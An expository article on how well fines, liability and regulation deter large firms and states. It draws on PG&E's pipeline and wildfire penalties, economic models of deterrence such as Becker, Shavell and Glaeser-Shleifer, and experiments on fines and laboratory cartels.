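# How well fines, liability and regulation deter powerful corporations and states

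## Fines, liability and regulation as deterrents

Fines, liability and regulation are the main legal tools governments use to try to keep companies, and sometimes other governments, from doing harm. All three work partly by deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more from it than it gains. Large companies and states can be hard to deter because they may have more money, lawyers and information than the enforcer, meaning the agency, prosecutor, court or other state that detects violations and imposes penalties.

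In September 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The pipeline belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern California with gas and electricity. In April 2015 the company's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, ordered it to pay $1.6 billion, the largest penalty in the commission's history. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that PG&E had broken safety rules 2,425 times over several decades. The commission's president, Michael Picker, wrote that the order should penalize the company and deter similar violations. In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of six felonies, and from January 2017 the company spent five years on probation under a court-appointed monitor.

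The results differed between PG&E's gas and electricity businesses. The monitor's last report, published with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021), described "sustained and substantial" reform in the gas business. No customer had died or been injured in a gas pipeline explosion since 2010. But the monitor also linked PG&E's electrical equipment to at least one catastrophic wildfire in every year since 2017. In the same court's *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022), William Alsup, the judge overseeing the probation, counted at least 31 wildfires and 113 deaths and wrote that the attempt to rehabilitate the company had failed. PG&E replied that its grid was "fundamentally safer" than in 2017. Its yearly spending on tree work had risen from $400 million to $1.4 billion, according to KQED's *PG&E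 Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'*. In 2020 the commission penalized PG&E again, this time for wildfires. The penalty was about $1.9 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020).

PG&E's gas business improved, but the $1.6 billion fine is only one possible cause. The monitor credited the deaths and the federal prosecution, and federal accident investigators had accepted PG&E's work on its pipeline pressure records in March 2013, two years before the penalty. Explosions on this scale are rare, so a decade without one is weak evidence that the fine made dangerous conduct less likely. Alsup traced the fires to tree clearance that PG&E had neglected for decades. They hardly show that the penalty backfired, but they suggest that a very large penalty for one hazard may do little about another hazard in the same firm.

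### Who imposes each, and who pays

A fine is a payment to a public authority for breaking a rule. Some agencies can impose fines under their own powers. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Administrative monetary penalties* (2011) describes a mild version, in which the agency issues a notice of violation with a penalty of up to $15,000, and the offender gets no criminal record or prison term. More serious offences may go to prosecutors, in which case a court sets the fine after a conviction.

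Liability is a legal duty to pay those one has harmed. A court usually imposes it after the harm, and the victims bring the case, so it can work even when no agency was paying attention. Under a negligence rule the defendant pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays regardless. California applies a strict rule to its electric utilities, which must bear the full cost of any wildfire their equipment starts even if they acted reasonably, according to Firehouse's *California's System of Handling Wildfire Liability will Raise Electric Bills* (2026). The drawback, as the title indicates, is that customers end up paying some of the cost, though they had no part in clearing or neglecting the trees.

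Regulation sets rules on conduct in advance and backs them with inspection, licences and penalties. Regulators can therefore act before anyone gets hurt, if they inspect in time. At a paper mill in Longview, Washington, a tank of caustic liquid burst in May 2026 and killed 11 workers. Safety rules were in force throughout the 43 weeks that the company, Nippon Dynawave, ran the tank after receiving a report that its walls were far too thin. After the deaths, the state cited 75 violations and imposed a safety fine of about $9.2 million, the largest in its history (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, *Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties*, 2026). Regulators may also check things other than those that cause the harm. PG&E obtained a state safety certificate because it met the requirements listed in the statute (Dalton, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation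 and is Awarded Safety Certificate*, 2022), at about the time that Alsup was calling the company a continuing menace to California.

The party named in a penalty is not necessarily the one that bears it. A company cannot go to prison, and when PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter for the 2018 Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise, California law capped the fine at $10,000 a count. With other charges and costs, the total came to $4 million. The judge said an individual would likely have received 90 years in prison, according to Fortune's *PG&E dodges 90 years in jail for fire* (2020).

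The San Bruno penalty was far larger, and the commission took some care over where it fell. Corporate Crime Reporter's *PG&E to Pay Record $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations* gives the division:

| Part of the penalty | Amount | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline safety improvements | $850 million | PG&E's own network, mostly in investments that earn it no profit |
| Bill credit | $400 million | PG&E's gas customers |
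| Fine | $300 million | The state's general fund |
| Other safety remedies | About $50 million | Measures to improve pipeline safety |

Shareholders had to bear the full cost, which PG&E could not recover through its rates. But the shareholders who paid were not quite the same ones who had benefited. Hart Energy reported that PG&E sold new stock to raise the $300 million. This diluted the holdings of anyone who owned shares in 2015, while an investor who had sold in 2009 lost nothing. Managers can escape even more easily. Alsup complained that PG&E's management kept collecting handsome salaries and bonuses from customer revenue while the company was on probation. When the offender is a government, the money comes from taxpayers.

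### What deterrence is, and what it is not

A threat deters through the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of being caught and made to pay it. For an actor that simply calculates, a $100 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of payment deters about as much as a certain fine of $10 million. Economists have built formal models on this calculation. A single announcement of a record fine shows the size of the penalty but not the probability of having to pay it.

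Criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the actor who suffers it, from general deterrence, its effect on others who hear of it. A penalty can have one effect without the other. PG&E's record after 2015 is evidence only about specific deterrence; studying general deterrence would require checking whether other pipeline operators began testing their pipes. The specific effect also looks doubtful in Facebook's case. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order (FTC 2019). The agency later accused it of failing to comply with the new settlement too, according to SC Media. The accusation alone doesn't prove a violation, and it doesn't show how other technology companies responded to the $5 billion penalty.

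Specific deterrence is harder to achieve with organisations because the people who suffered the penalty may leave. During the four and a half years of PG&E's monitorship, the company had five chief executives, six heads of gas operations and at least 45 board members. A penalty can still have a lasting effect through a firm's rules and budgets, but that is different from a person remembering time in prison.

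Compensating victims is a separate aim from deterrence. The $300 million of the San Bruno penalty that went to the state's general fund may have had some deterrent effect, but it didn't compensate any victims. Insurance can compensate victims in full but cost the firm that caused the harm very little, unless its premiums rise. A penalty can also fail both to deter and to compensate. According to Alsup, almost all the survivors of PG&E's fires were still waiting for compensation in January 2022.

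Incapacitation makes an act impossible instead of unprofitable. Prison does this to a person, and withdrawing a licence or shutting down the dangerous activity does it to a firm. The district court's final comments on PG&E describe an example. After the 2017 fires, Alsup urged the company to switch off power lines at risk from uncleared trees whenever a windstorm approached. PG&E resisted, then adopted the idea. In the 2019 season, despite severe storms, none of its local distribution lines started a fire, although a high-voltage transmission line did. Photographs showed hundreds of trees and limbs lying across lines that had been switched off, which could not start a fire whatever penalty PG&E expected. However, customers complained about the outages, and PG&E loosened its criteria for shutoffs. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line in a windstorm and started a fire that killed four people.

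### In what sense firms and states are superhuman

An organisation can be more capable than any single person without being wiser. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers makes a strong version of this claim. He argues that corporations already meet the textbook definition of an intelligent agent because they take in information, hold goals, make plans and spend resources to carry them out. He puts governments, unions and churches in the same category. None of these has a fixed lifespan, so their wealth can compound for longer than a human life and then be turned into political power. They can also split, merge and set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible for what.

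Kuipers argues that much human behaviour depends on shame and guilt rather than law, and that a corporation as such can feel neither. A firm that cares only about avoiding punishment may lobby to change the law or treat its fines as a business cost. If he is right, society has to rely more on legal penalties to restrain firms than to restrain people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that corporations are generally superhuman only at work that divides well among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company of Microsoft's size that set out in 2010 to play the board game Go could have done little better than pick its strongest player. A corporation is also no faster than the people in it, and its strategy is usually worse than its smartest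 employee could have devised.

Yudkowsky's distinction is the more useful one for enforcement. Many people can share the work of reading a million documents, fighting lawsuits in twenty places at once and commenting on every draft rule, but deciding what to do about a worrying inspection report is hard to divide. So a firm may be superhuman at contesting a penalty but ordinary at avoiding the violation, which would make penalties less effective. Yudkowsky also observes that a corporation is made of people with interests of their own. An executive may pass up a gain for the company out of fear of personal liability, so charging a manager can work where fining the firm does not.

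Like corporations, states can last a long time and divide work among many people, but they also write laws and command police and armies. Kuipers remarks that the largest companies deal with states as peers, being weaker than a few states but stronger than most.

### Power relative to the enforcer

Enforcers are organisations too. Like Facebook, the FTC does not age and can divide its work among lawyers. It is therefore more useful to compare a firm's strength with that of whoever has to catch and punish it than with that of a person. A firm's strength relative to its enforcer has at least five sources, and an offender can be strong in one and weak in another.

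An enforcer with less money, fewer staff or less willingness to spend them on a long case may accept a smaller penalty sooner. FTC chairman Joe Simons defended the agency's settlement with Facebook by saying that going to court would have taken years and won less relief, AdExchanger reported.

Offenders are less likely to be caught when they control the information about what went wrong, which they usually know first and sometimes alone. The jury in PG&E's 2016 trial found that the company had misled investigators about how it identified high-risk pipelines, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). Concealment can also be less direct. PG&E used outside contractors to inspect and clear trees, and after a fire it often lacked the records and had to beg the contractors for them. Alsup thought the arrangement served partly as a defence in litigation.

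Corporations and states are harder to deter when they can move their headquarters, money or activity to a place with milder law. Kuipers notes that large corporations act globally and keep their headquarters where governments are congenial. PG&E has almost no ability to move because its pipes, wires and customers are in California.

PG&E is hard to replace, and the enforcer, or the public behind it, needs the company to keep operating. PG&E warned that an earlier proposal for a $2.25 billion fine would push it to the edge of bankruptcy, and Picker said that a larger fine would mean higher costs for customers. When Alsup first proposed switching off lines in windstorms, the company reminded him that people depended on electricity. These arguments may be both self-serving and true. In September 2026, after wildfire reforms had failed, PG&E announced that it would postpone roughly $2 billion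 of investment to strengthen its finances (Vacar and Rasmus, 2026, *PG&E to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*). A regulator that weakens such a company's finances risks weakening its service as well.

Finally, companies can influence the enforcer through lobbying, campaign money, jobs or familiarity. Two members of the California commission recused themselves from the San Bruno vote after the release of improper e-mails with PG&E executives, including company requests to change the judge in a case about its rates. The commission still imposed its record penalty, so such influence does not always secure the outcome a company wants. It may matter more in the years before an accident; San Bruno's mayor blamed the explosion on lax oversight as well as on PG&E.

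### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers cannot separate all these influences by studying one company's history, so they also use mathematical models and experiments. Models can be used to calculate how large a fine must be to deter an offender who can spend money on escaping it, but the answer depends on assumptions that still have to be checked against real firms. Experiments provide the best evidence of cause and effect because researchers randomly assign who faces the threat. Their weakness is scale, since volunteers playing for small sums and managers answering questions about an imaginary case have little in common with a utility facing a $2 billion penalty.

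Enforcement statistics cover real firms and fines, and can show whether violations fall after an inspection, both at the inspected plant and at neighbouring ones. But an agency can count only the violations it finds, so a recorded fall may mean that firms are complying more or that they are hiding violations better. Agencies also tend to inspect firms they already suspect, which can make punishment look useless or even harmful.

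Internal documents are the most direct evidence of how a company made a decision, since they may record what managers knew and whether they weighed a likely penalty against a likely profit. But most of these documents become public through lawsuits and leaks, and a company that considered breaking the law and decided against it rarely ends up in court. Prosecution records similarly show what large offenders paid and how often they were prosecuted again, but not the crimes that the threat of punishment prevented.

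Studies of lobbying, and of officials who move between agencies and industry, can test whether firms influence regulators instead of changing their own conduct. But this influence is hard to identify, because a regulator who agrees with a company may just think the company is right. For states, the cases are few and differ widely, and a government that gives in at the first hint of sanctions may never appear in a list of sanctioned states.

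## Economic models of when penalties stop deterring a powerful firm

Economists model deterrence as a comparison that an offender makes before acting. Jeremy Bentham set out most of the idea in 1789, but the subject received little attention until the economist Gary Becker revived it in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Shavell and Polinsky, 2000) surveys the large literature that followed.

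Suppose a firm gains G from a violation and keeps the gain whatever happens later. With probability p, an enforcer makes it pay a penalty F. On average the violation is worth G − pF, while obeying the rule brings nothing extra. The firm therefore obeys if G − pF is zero or less, which is the same as

p × F ≥ G.

The smallest fine that deters a firm is G/p, where G is the firm's gain from the violation and p is the probability of punishment. If a hypothetical chemical company would save $100 million by leaving out a safety system and had a 10% chance of being punished, the fine would have to be at least $1 billion. At exactly $1 billion, the expected fine equals the gain. Counting this tie as deterrence is a convention that Polinsky and Shavell (2005) adopt for simplicity in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*.

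This assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) point out in *Public Enforcement of Law* that smaller fines are enough to deter risk-averse offenders. The owner of a single factory is probably more risk-averse than a corporation whose shareholders have spread their money over hundreds of companies.

Economists do not usually aim to stop every violation. Polinsky and Shavell recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, so a violation that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of being detected would carry a $4,000 fine. An offender who gains more than $1,000 will still go ahead, which they count as a benefit to society. If the harm exceeds the gain, the fine is larger than G/p, the gain divided by the probability of detection, and the firm obeys.

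Becker's best-known result is that an enforcer can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more, since only the product of p and F matters. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection deters as well as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance, and it requires fewer inspectors. By the same reasoning, a $10 billion fine with a 1% chance of detection would deter the chemical company.

The condition does not depend on the offender's size. A company with ten times the staff of another but the same gain, fine and chance of punishment makes the same choice, and the choice also stays the same if the gain and the fine both grow tenfold. So if penalties work less well on powerful firms, power must either change one of these three numbers or limit how large the fine can be.

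### Late payment

A penalty that arrives years after the gain deters less, because the firm can invest the money in the meantime. If the firm pays n years later and discounts the future at a yearly rate r, the fine has to be at least G(1 + r)ⁿ/p. With a ten-year delay and a 7% rate, the fine needed to deter the chemical company rises from $1 billion to about $1.97 billion. With a five-year delay, slightly longer than the one between the San Bruno explosion and PG&E's penalty, it rises to $1.40 billion.

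A firm with many lawyers can weaken a penalty by lengthening the delay before it pays. Of the ways a firm's power weakens penalties, this is the easiest to correct, because a court could cancel the effect entirely by adding interest at the firm's own discount rate. Economists have reconstructed a calculation of this kind from the internal papers of DuPont, the American chemical company.

### Fines larger than the firm can pay

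A firm cannot lose more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm and treats the liability as if it were $30,000. If the chemical company can pay only $600 million, any fine above that amount deters it no more than a $600 million fine would. The enforcer can then restore deterrence only by raising the chance of punishment to one in six. If the company also pays the $600 million ten years late, the chance has to be about one in three.

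In 1981 the American law professor John Coffee described a "deterrence trap" in the punishment of corporate crime. When the chance of detection is low, the fine needed to deter a company may exceed everything it owns, and legislators cannot solve this by raising the statutory fine. Coffee also stressed that a fine close to the most a company could pay would hurt workers, creditors and customers who had no part in the crime.

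Shavell adds the firm's choice of how careful to be. Care costs x and lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident causes a loss L, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral firm with assets y, smaller than L, minimizes x + p(x)y instead, so it takes too little care. Under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets. A negligence rule does somewhat better, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability, which can make that care worthwhile even if the firm could not cover the whole loss.

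Compulsory insurance is an obvious remedy, because firms short of assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would cover losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. Compulsory cover makes the firm face the full expected loss through its premium, as long as the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. If the insurer cannot, compulsory cover may make the firm less careful. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The utility may train its operators less well than if its own $200 million were at risk.

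In such cases, requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets may be better, as Shavell argues in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004). But a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage at worst and only $100,000 on average, and a minimum based on the worst case would exclude owners who could easily pay the average.

Judgment-proof firms have few assets relative to the harm they can do, and a richer firm running the same plant is easier to deter, so none of this shows that penalties fail against powerful firms in particular. But large firms can still be hard to deter. Some products, such as a drug with dangerous side effects, can cause losses that exhaust even a large company's assets. A large company can also put a hazardous activity into a subsidiary with few assets. Making the parent company liable, one of Shavell's remedies, would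 remove the advantage of doing this. Economists have looked for evidence of the practice in the data.

### Paying to escape the penalty

A rich firm can also spend money to avoid punishment. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) builds its model around this, which it calls the subversion of justice. The term covers lawful methods, such as better lawyers and delay, as well as bribery and intimidation.

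Suppose the chemical company, once caught, can end the case for $300 million. It will never pay a larger fine, so the effective penalty is $300 million whether the law provides for $1 billion or $10 billion, and the chance of punishment must reach one in three to deter it. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that enforcers can rarely combine very high fines with a very low chance of detection, because such fines give offenders the strongest reason to escape them. A state facing another state's penalty may be in a similar position, since it can often refuse to pay if it accepts some diplomatic damage.

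The firm's cost of escaping a penalty, X, depends on the officials. A judge or regulator gets some benefit from enforcing the law, such as a promotion or a clear conscience. The firm can make enforcement unpleasant by complaining to superiors, attacking the official's character or funding political opponents. The official gives up when the unpleasantness matches the benefit, and X is the firm's cost of reaching that point. X is high where officials are independent and have careers to protect.

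The model compares strict liability, negligence, regulation and having no rule at all. To put the chemical company into it, suppose that the chance of an accident is 10% without the safety system and 2% with it, and that an inspector who looks for the system has a 50% chance of noticing that it is missing. The smallest fine that makes the company spend $100 million on the system depends on the rule:

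- Under regulation the company pays if the inspector notices, so the fine must be at least $100 million divided by 0.5, or $200 million.
- Under negligence it pays if there is an accident and the system was missing. The fine must be at least $100 million divided by 0.1, or $1 billion.
- Under strict liability it pays after any accident. Installing the system lowers the chance of paying by only eight percentage points, so the fine must be at least $1.25 billion.

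A fine works only if it is smaller than the cost of escaping it.

| Cost of escape | Rules that can make the company install the system |
|---|---|
| Below $200 million | None |
| $200 million to $1 billion | Regulation |
| $1 billion to $1.25 billion | Regulation or negligence |
| Above $1.25 billion | Regulation, negligence or strict liability |

If escaping a penalty costs the firm $300 million, only regulation works, with a fine between $200 million and $300 million. This holds even if inspectors are no more honest than judges. Regulation can use smaller fines because an inspector is more likely to find a missing precaution than an accident is to happen, and a firm will spend less to escape a smaller fine. Glaeser and Shleifer assume this difference in probabilities, which is plausible for a warning label or a guard on a machine but less so for the condition of thousands of miles of buried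 pipe.

Regulation is wasteful, however, because every plant must install the system, including those where it would do nothing to prevent accidents. The model assumes that a regulator cannot tell which plants these are. If the system is useless at a fifth of plants, regulation is better than no rule only when an accident does more than about $1.56 billion of harm. (In general, the harm D must exceed C/[(1 − s)(P₁ − P₂)], where C is the cost of the precaution, s is the share of plants where it is useless, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of an accident without and with it.) Strict liability avoids this waste because the owner of a plant where the system is useless will skip it and accept the risk of a fine. Negligence can avoid it too, but only if these plants have accidents less often than an ordinary plant without the system. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore prefer courts to regulators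 when escaping a penalty is expensive enough.

Where escaping the penalty costs less than $200 million, they recommend no rule at all, because the company would leave out the system anyway and the money it spent on corrupting or exhausting officials would be an added loss. They give an example from Russia, where the government set up an anti-monopoly commission in 1992. The commission could not stand up to the large enterprises and instead compiled lists of small firms, including bakeries. These firms often had to pay bribes to get off the lists.

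In this model, larger companies are harder to deter. A company one-tenth as large would save $10 million by leaving out the system, and every fine in the table would shrink to a tenth. If escape still cost $300 million, even strict liability would work, because the fine it needs would be only $125 million, less than the cost of escape. At the original size, only regulation works. If the company grew by more than half, regulation would need a fine above $300 million, and nothing would work. Glaeser and Shleifer describe the same effect as a competitive advantage, because a subverting firm pays less per unit of output as it grows.

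The result depends on X rising more slowly than the firm's size, which the paper assumes rather than derives. If X grew in proportion to size, size would again make no difference. The paper acknowledges an exception when two equally powerful firms fight over the same judge, who can sell the decision to the higher bidder. Public attention might also make an official harder to pressure in a large case than in a small one, and a government can assign its best staff to the largest companies.

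The timing of the spending also matters. Glaeser and Shleifer write that the firm builds in advance its capacity to hurt officials, but their thresholds hold only if it pays X after an enforcer catches it. A company that had to spend $300 million beforehand would need more than three violations, each gaining it $100 million, to make the spending worthwhile. So the model fits hiring lawyers for a case better than it fits keeping a permanent lobbying office, unless the office serves many cases, which is most likely at a large firm.

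Glaeser and Shleifer use the model to explain why American governments turned from lawsuits to regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917. Firms had grown enormously. In 1888 a modest Boston railroad had three times as many employees as the state of Massachusetts. Courts did little for the people such firms hurt. By one estimate they cite, the families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing. This history fits the model loosely. They concede that the reforms came years or decades after firms had grown. Nobody measured the cost of escaping penalties or tested whether the agencies made conduct safer.

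The published version, *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), also considers combining regulation with private lawsuits. Critics think it still treats regulators too favorably. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* objects that firms can subvert both courts and agencies, so neither is better in general. The model allows for this, since its regulators are as easy to subvert as its judges. But it does not include regulators who write the rules to suit an industry, and a small fine would be no protection in that case.

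### When the enforcer will not impose the full penalty

Enforcers' reluctance to impose large fines may limit deterrence. In *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail*, Werle (2019) imagines a bank that can make $500 million from illegal transactions with a 10% chance of prosecution. A $5 billion fine would remove the expected profit. But regulators believe that a fine of $2 billion or more could set off a financial crisis, and the bank's managers know this, so they expect any fine to be smaller. The expected fine is therefore at most $200 million, which leaves an expected profit of at least $300 million.

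The calculation is the same as for a judgment-proof firm, but the bank is not short of money in the same sense, and it carries on as a healthy business after paying the reduced fine. A firm can infer in advance from bailouts, government contracts or a lack of competitors that it will get such treatment. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told a Senate committee that the size of some institutions made them difficult to prosecute. The maximum penalty for such a firm can still be large. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to evading American sanctions and paid $8.9 billion, although French officials had warned that the penalty could endanger the financial system.

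Werle's formal model is a game in which three players move in turn, each anticipating how the next will respond. The government announces how hard it will investigate and what it will do to guilty firms and managers. The firm sets the manager's pay and decides how much to spend on a compliance department to detect crimes by employees. The manager then divides his effort between honest work and illegal work that raises the firm's revenue and may bring him private benefits such as bribes. Whether the illegal work ends in an actual crime depends partly on chance, as when a falling market exposes a fraud.

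Prosecutors rely heavily on firms to report crimes by their own employees, and they offer lower fines in return. In 2016 the US Justice Department began a trial programme for foreign bribery cases that offered up to 50% off the bottom of the usual range of fines. Suppose a chemical company discovers a crime for which it would owe $1 billion if caught, or $500 million if it reports the crime itself. An investigation is already open, and the company thinks prosecutors have an 80% chance of finding the evidence unaided. Silence has an expected cost of $800 million, so the company reports. If prosecutors are afraid to fine it more than $600 million, the expected cost of silence falls to $480 million, which is less than the $500 million for reporting, so the company keeps quiet. If the proper fine is so large that even half of it exceeds $600 million, the company would pay $600 million whether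 it reports or is caught, so it does better to stay silent and possibly pay nothing.

The full condition in Werle's model makes reporting less attractive still. For each crime, the firm's return from searching a little harder is

qF − R − (1 − q)(M + J) − c.

Here q is the chance that the government discovers the crime on its own, F is the fine for a crime it discovers, and R is the lower fine for a crime the firm reports. M is the manager's own fine, J is his loss from going to prison, and c is the cost of the extra searching. The manager's penalties count against the firm because he will want higher pay if he is more likely to suffer them. When the ceiling caps F and R at the same amount, the expression is negative whatever the other numbers are, and the firm has no financial reason to look for crimes.

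This problem also affects firms that are not too important to punish. With a 10% chance of discovery, reporting would pay only if the discount exceeded 90%, even for a firm that would have to pay its fine in full. The ceiling extends the problem to cases where discovery is likely. The model also assumes that a firm reports every crime it finds, so its only choice is how hard to look. Real firms can hide what they find. Werle suspects that some run internal investigations but tell prosecutors only what the prosecutors already know.

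### The firm pays, but a manager decides

The example so far treats the chemical company as one person. In practice, a manager decides whether to install the safety system, and shareholders pay the fine. Suppose the manager would get a bonus of 1% of the savings from not installing it, or $1 million. The threat of a $1 billion fine restrains the company, but it affects her only to the extent that she might lose her job, her shares or her bonus. If the fine comes ten years later, she will probably have left the company, as PG&E's turnover of chief executives suggests.

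The gap between a manager's interests and the company's can also benefit society. If the violation carries a 10% chance of ending a career worth $20 million to the manager, her expected loss is $2 million, and she will refuse even if the company would profit. The law professor Jonathan Macey, whose work Werle reviews, argues that managers are generally more cautious than shareholders and thinks it implausible that large public companies choose them for their willingness to commit crimes.

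In the simplest models, it does not matter whether the government punishes the company or its manager. A fined company can cut the manager's pay, and a manager at risk of prison can demand higher pay, so each passes the penalty on to the other. This works only if the company can observe the manager's conduct and someone can pay. Werle's condition for full deterrence adds together the company's fine, the manager's fine and the cost of prison to the manager. If the company will pay no more than $600 million and the manager owns $20 million, their fines total at most $620 million, so fines alone are not enough when deterrence requires $1 billion.

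Economists usually treat prison as a last resort because fines only transfer money, while prisons cost money to run and take people out of work. Werle answers with Coffee's 1980 argument that the first part of a prison sentence provides most of the deterrence, because the stigma, the break with family and the loss of freedom begin immediately. A short sentence can therefore frighten a manager nearly as much as a long one, so the government would do better to make prison more likely than to make sentences longer. Polinsky and Shavell also think the early years may deter most, partly because people discount distant ones.

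### Restoring deterrence

More optimistic economists use the same condition to work out how to restore deterrence. If a firm gains $100 million from a violation and will pay at most $300 million in penalties, the enforcer has to punish at least one violation in three. That may be feasible when violations are easy to see or when workers and customers report them, but it costs money. Polinsky and Shavell show that even an ideal enforcer would usually accept some violations instead of paying to prevent the last few, so a good policy can leave some violations undeterred.

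Firms might do some of the detection themselves. The economist Nuno Garoupa, whose model Werle built on, concluded that a discount for self-reporting can always bring firms to cooperate, but the ceiling on fines overturns that conclusion. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* describes another obstacle, which arises when the probability of detection depends on monitoring. The enforcer then cannot set that probability separately from the fine, and a harsher expected punishment may reduce deterrence.

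Werle recommends personal liability because a manager is rarely too important to the economy to punish. He would accept bans from an industry as well as prison. But his formula implies that a heavier penalty for the manager makes the firm less willing to look for her crime, so prosecutors may lose the evidence they need to convict her. He therefore wants prosecutors to investigate independently and to put outside monitors into guilty firms. He would also have judges check that prosecutors have collected enough evidence before approving a deferred prosecution agreement, a deal in which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company pays and meets set conditions. These proposals fit the model well, but they depend on prosecutors having enough staff to examine a very large company without much help from it.

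A fine can also be set at k times the gain. The condition for deterrence then becomes p × k ≥ 1, whatever the size of the gain. With a 10% chance of punishment, a fine of ten times the gain is enough for any violation. Taking back only the gain is much too weak, since the firm would keep 90% of it on average. Using a multiple of the gain would remove fixed legal limits such as California's cap on the fine for the Camp Fire deaths, though a court would still have to work out the gain from the firm's accounts. It would not increase the amount a firm can pay or make escape harder. With a tenfold fine, violations worth more than $60 million would still be profitable for the chemical company if it can pay only $600 million, as would those worth more than $30 million if it can escape for $300 million.

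## Experiments with players, managers and inspected plants

In the models, adding a fine can only make a violation less attractive. The best-known field test of that prediction, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), found the opposite. It followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six randomly chosen centres put up a notice that parents more than ten minutes late would be fined 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time. The other four centres never had a fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew theirs without explanation.

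| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine was small. A baby-sitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came after half past four, so a late parent paid roughly the market rate for half an hour of child care. That explains why the fine deterred few parents, but not why lateness doubled.

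Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that parents treated the fine as a price. They may have seen the teacher's wait as a kindness they should not abuse, but once it carried a charge, they could buy it as often as they liked without guilt. The second is that parents learned from the fine how lenient the centre was. Their contract did not mention lateness, so for all they knew, a centre might expel the child of a parent who was late too often. In the formal version of this explanation, parents cannot tell a strict owner, who would expel the child, from a mild one, who can only charge a fine. An owner who announces a fine reveals that she is mild, and parents then come as late as they like.

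The second explanation accounts more easily for the last four weeks, because parents still knew after the fine was removed that the owner was lenient. The first must also assume that a service, once sold, remains a commodity even when it is free. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either. The difference matters for companies because, if Kuipers is right that a corporation cannot feel guilt, a fine can displace guilt only in its employees. But a company can still learn from a modest settlement that its regulator is unlikely to take away its licence.

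The famous result rests on little evidence, though, and may not be general. All ten centres were in one part of one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. In *Is a Fine Still a Price*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues repeated the study as an online survey in which people read about a day-care centre and predicted how they would behave. The fine reduced the lateness people predicted, and their moral view of being late did not change in the way the price explanation requires. The survey is a weak replication, since Haifa's parents took several weeks to discover how late they could be.

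### Laboratory cartels

Price-fixing is closer to the conduct of large firms. Nobody can count the secret cartels that a fine has prevented, so Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, let people form cartels in a laboratory. The 390 participants, recruited in Stockholm and Rome, acted as firms and played in pairs for real money. In every round, each player chose a price from 0 to 12. If both chose the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points, and if both chose 9, each earned 180. But a player who dropped to 7 while the other stayed at 9 earned 296 and left the other with 20. Players could discuss prices first, which counted as forming a cartel, but they did not have to keep any agreement they made.

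Each participant played under one set of rules. Under the simplest, cartels were legal. Under the "fine" rules, an authority had a 10% chance each round of catching a cartel and fining each member 200 points, and a member who reported the cartel still paid the fine. Under "leniency", a member who reported alone paid no fine. Under "reward", that member also received the 200 points that the partner paid.

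| | No law | Fine | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in which a pair had a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The expected fine was 20 points a round, and a cartel that kept its price at 9 earned each member an extra 80. By the deterrence condition, the fine should not have stopped any cartel whose members trusted each other. It still reduced the number of cartels, perhaps because so many members cheated that the actual gain was much smaller.

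Average prices nevertheless rose slightly under the fine, because the remaining cartels held together better. A player whose partner cheated could use the law against them by reporting the cartel, although both players then lost 200 points. Of the cheated players, 29% did this. When the researchers removed the option to report in extra sessions in Rome, the average price inside cartels fell from 5.0 to 3.6. Cheated players reported even when they would never meet the same partner again, so they seem to have wanted to punish the cheat rather than protect future profits.

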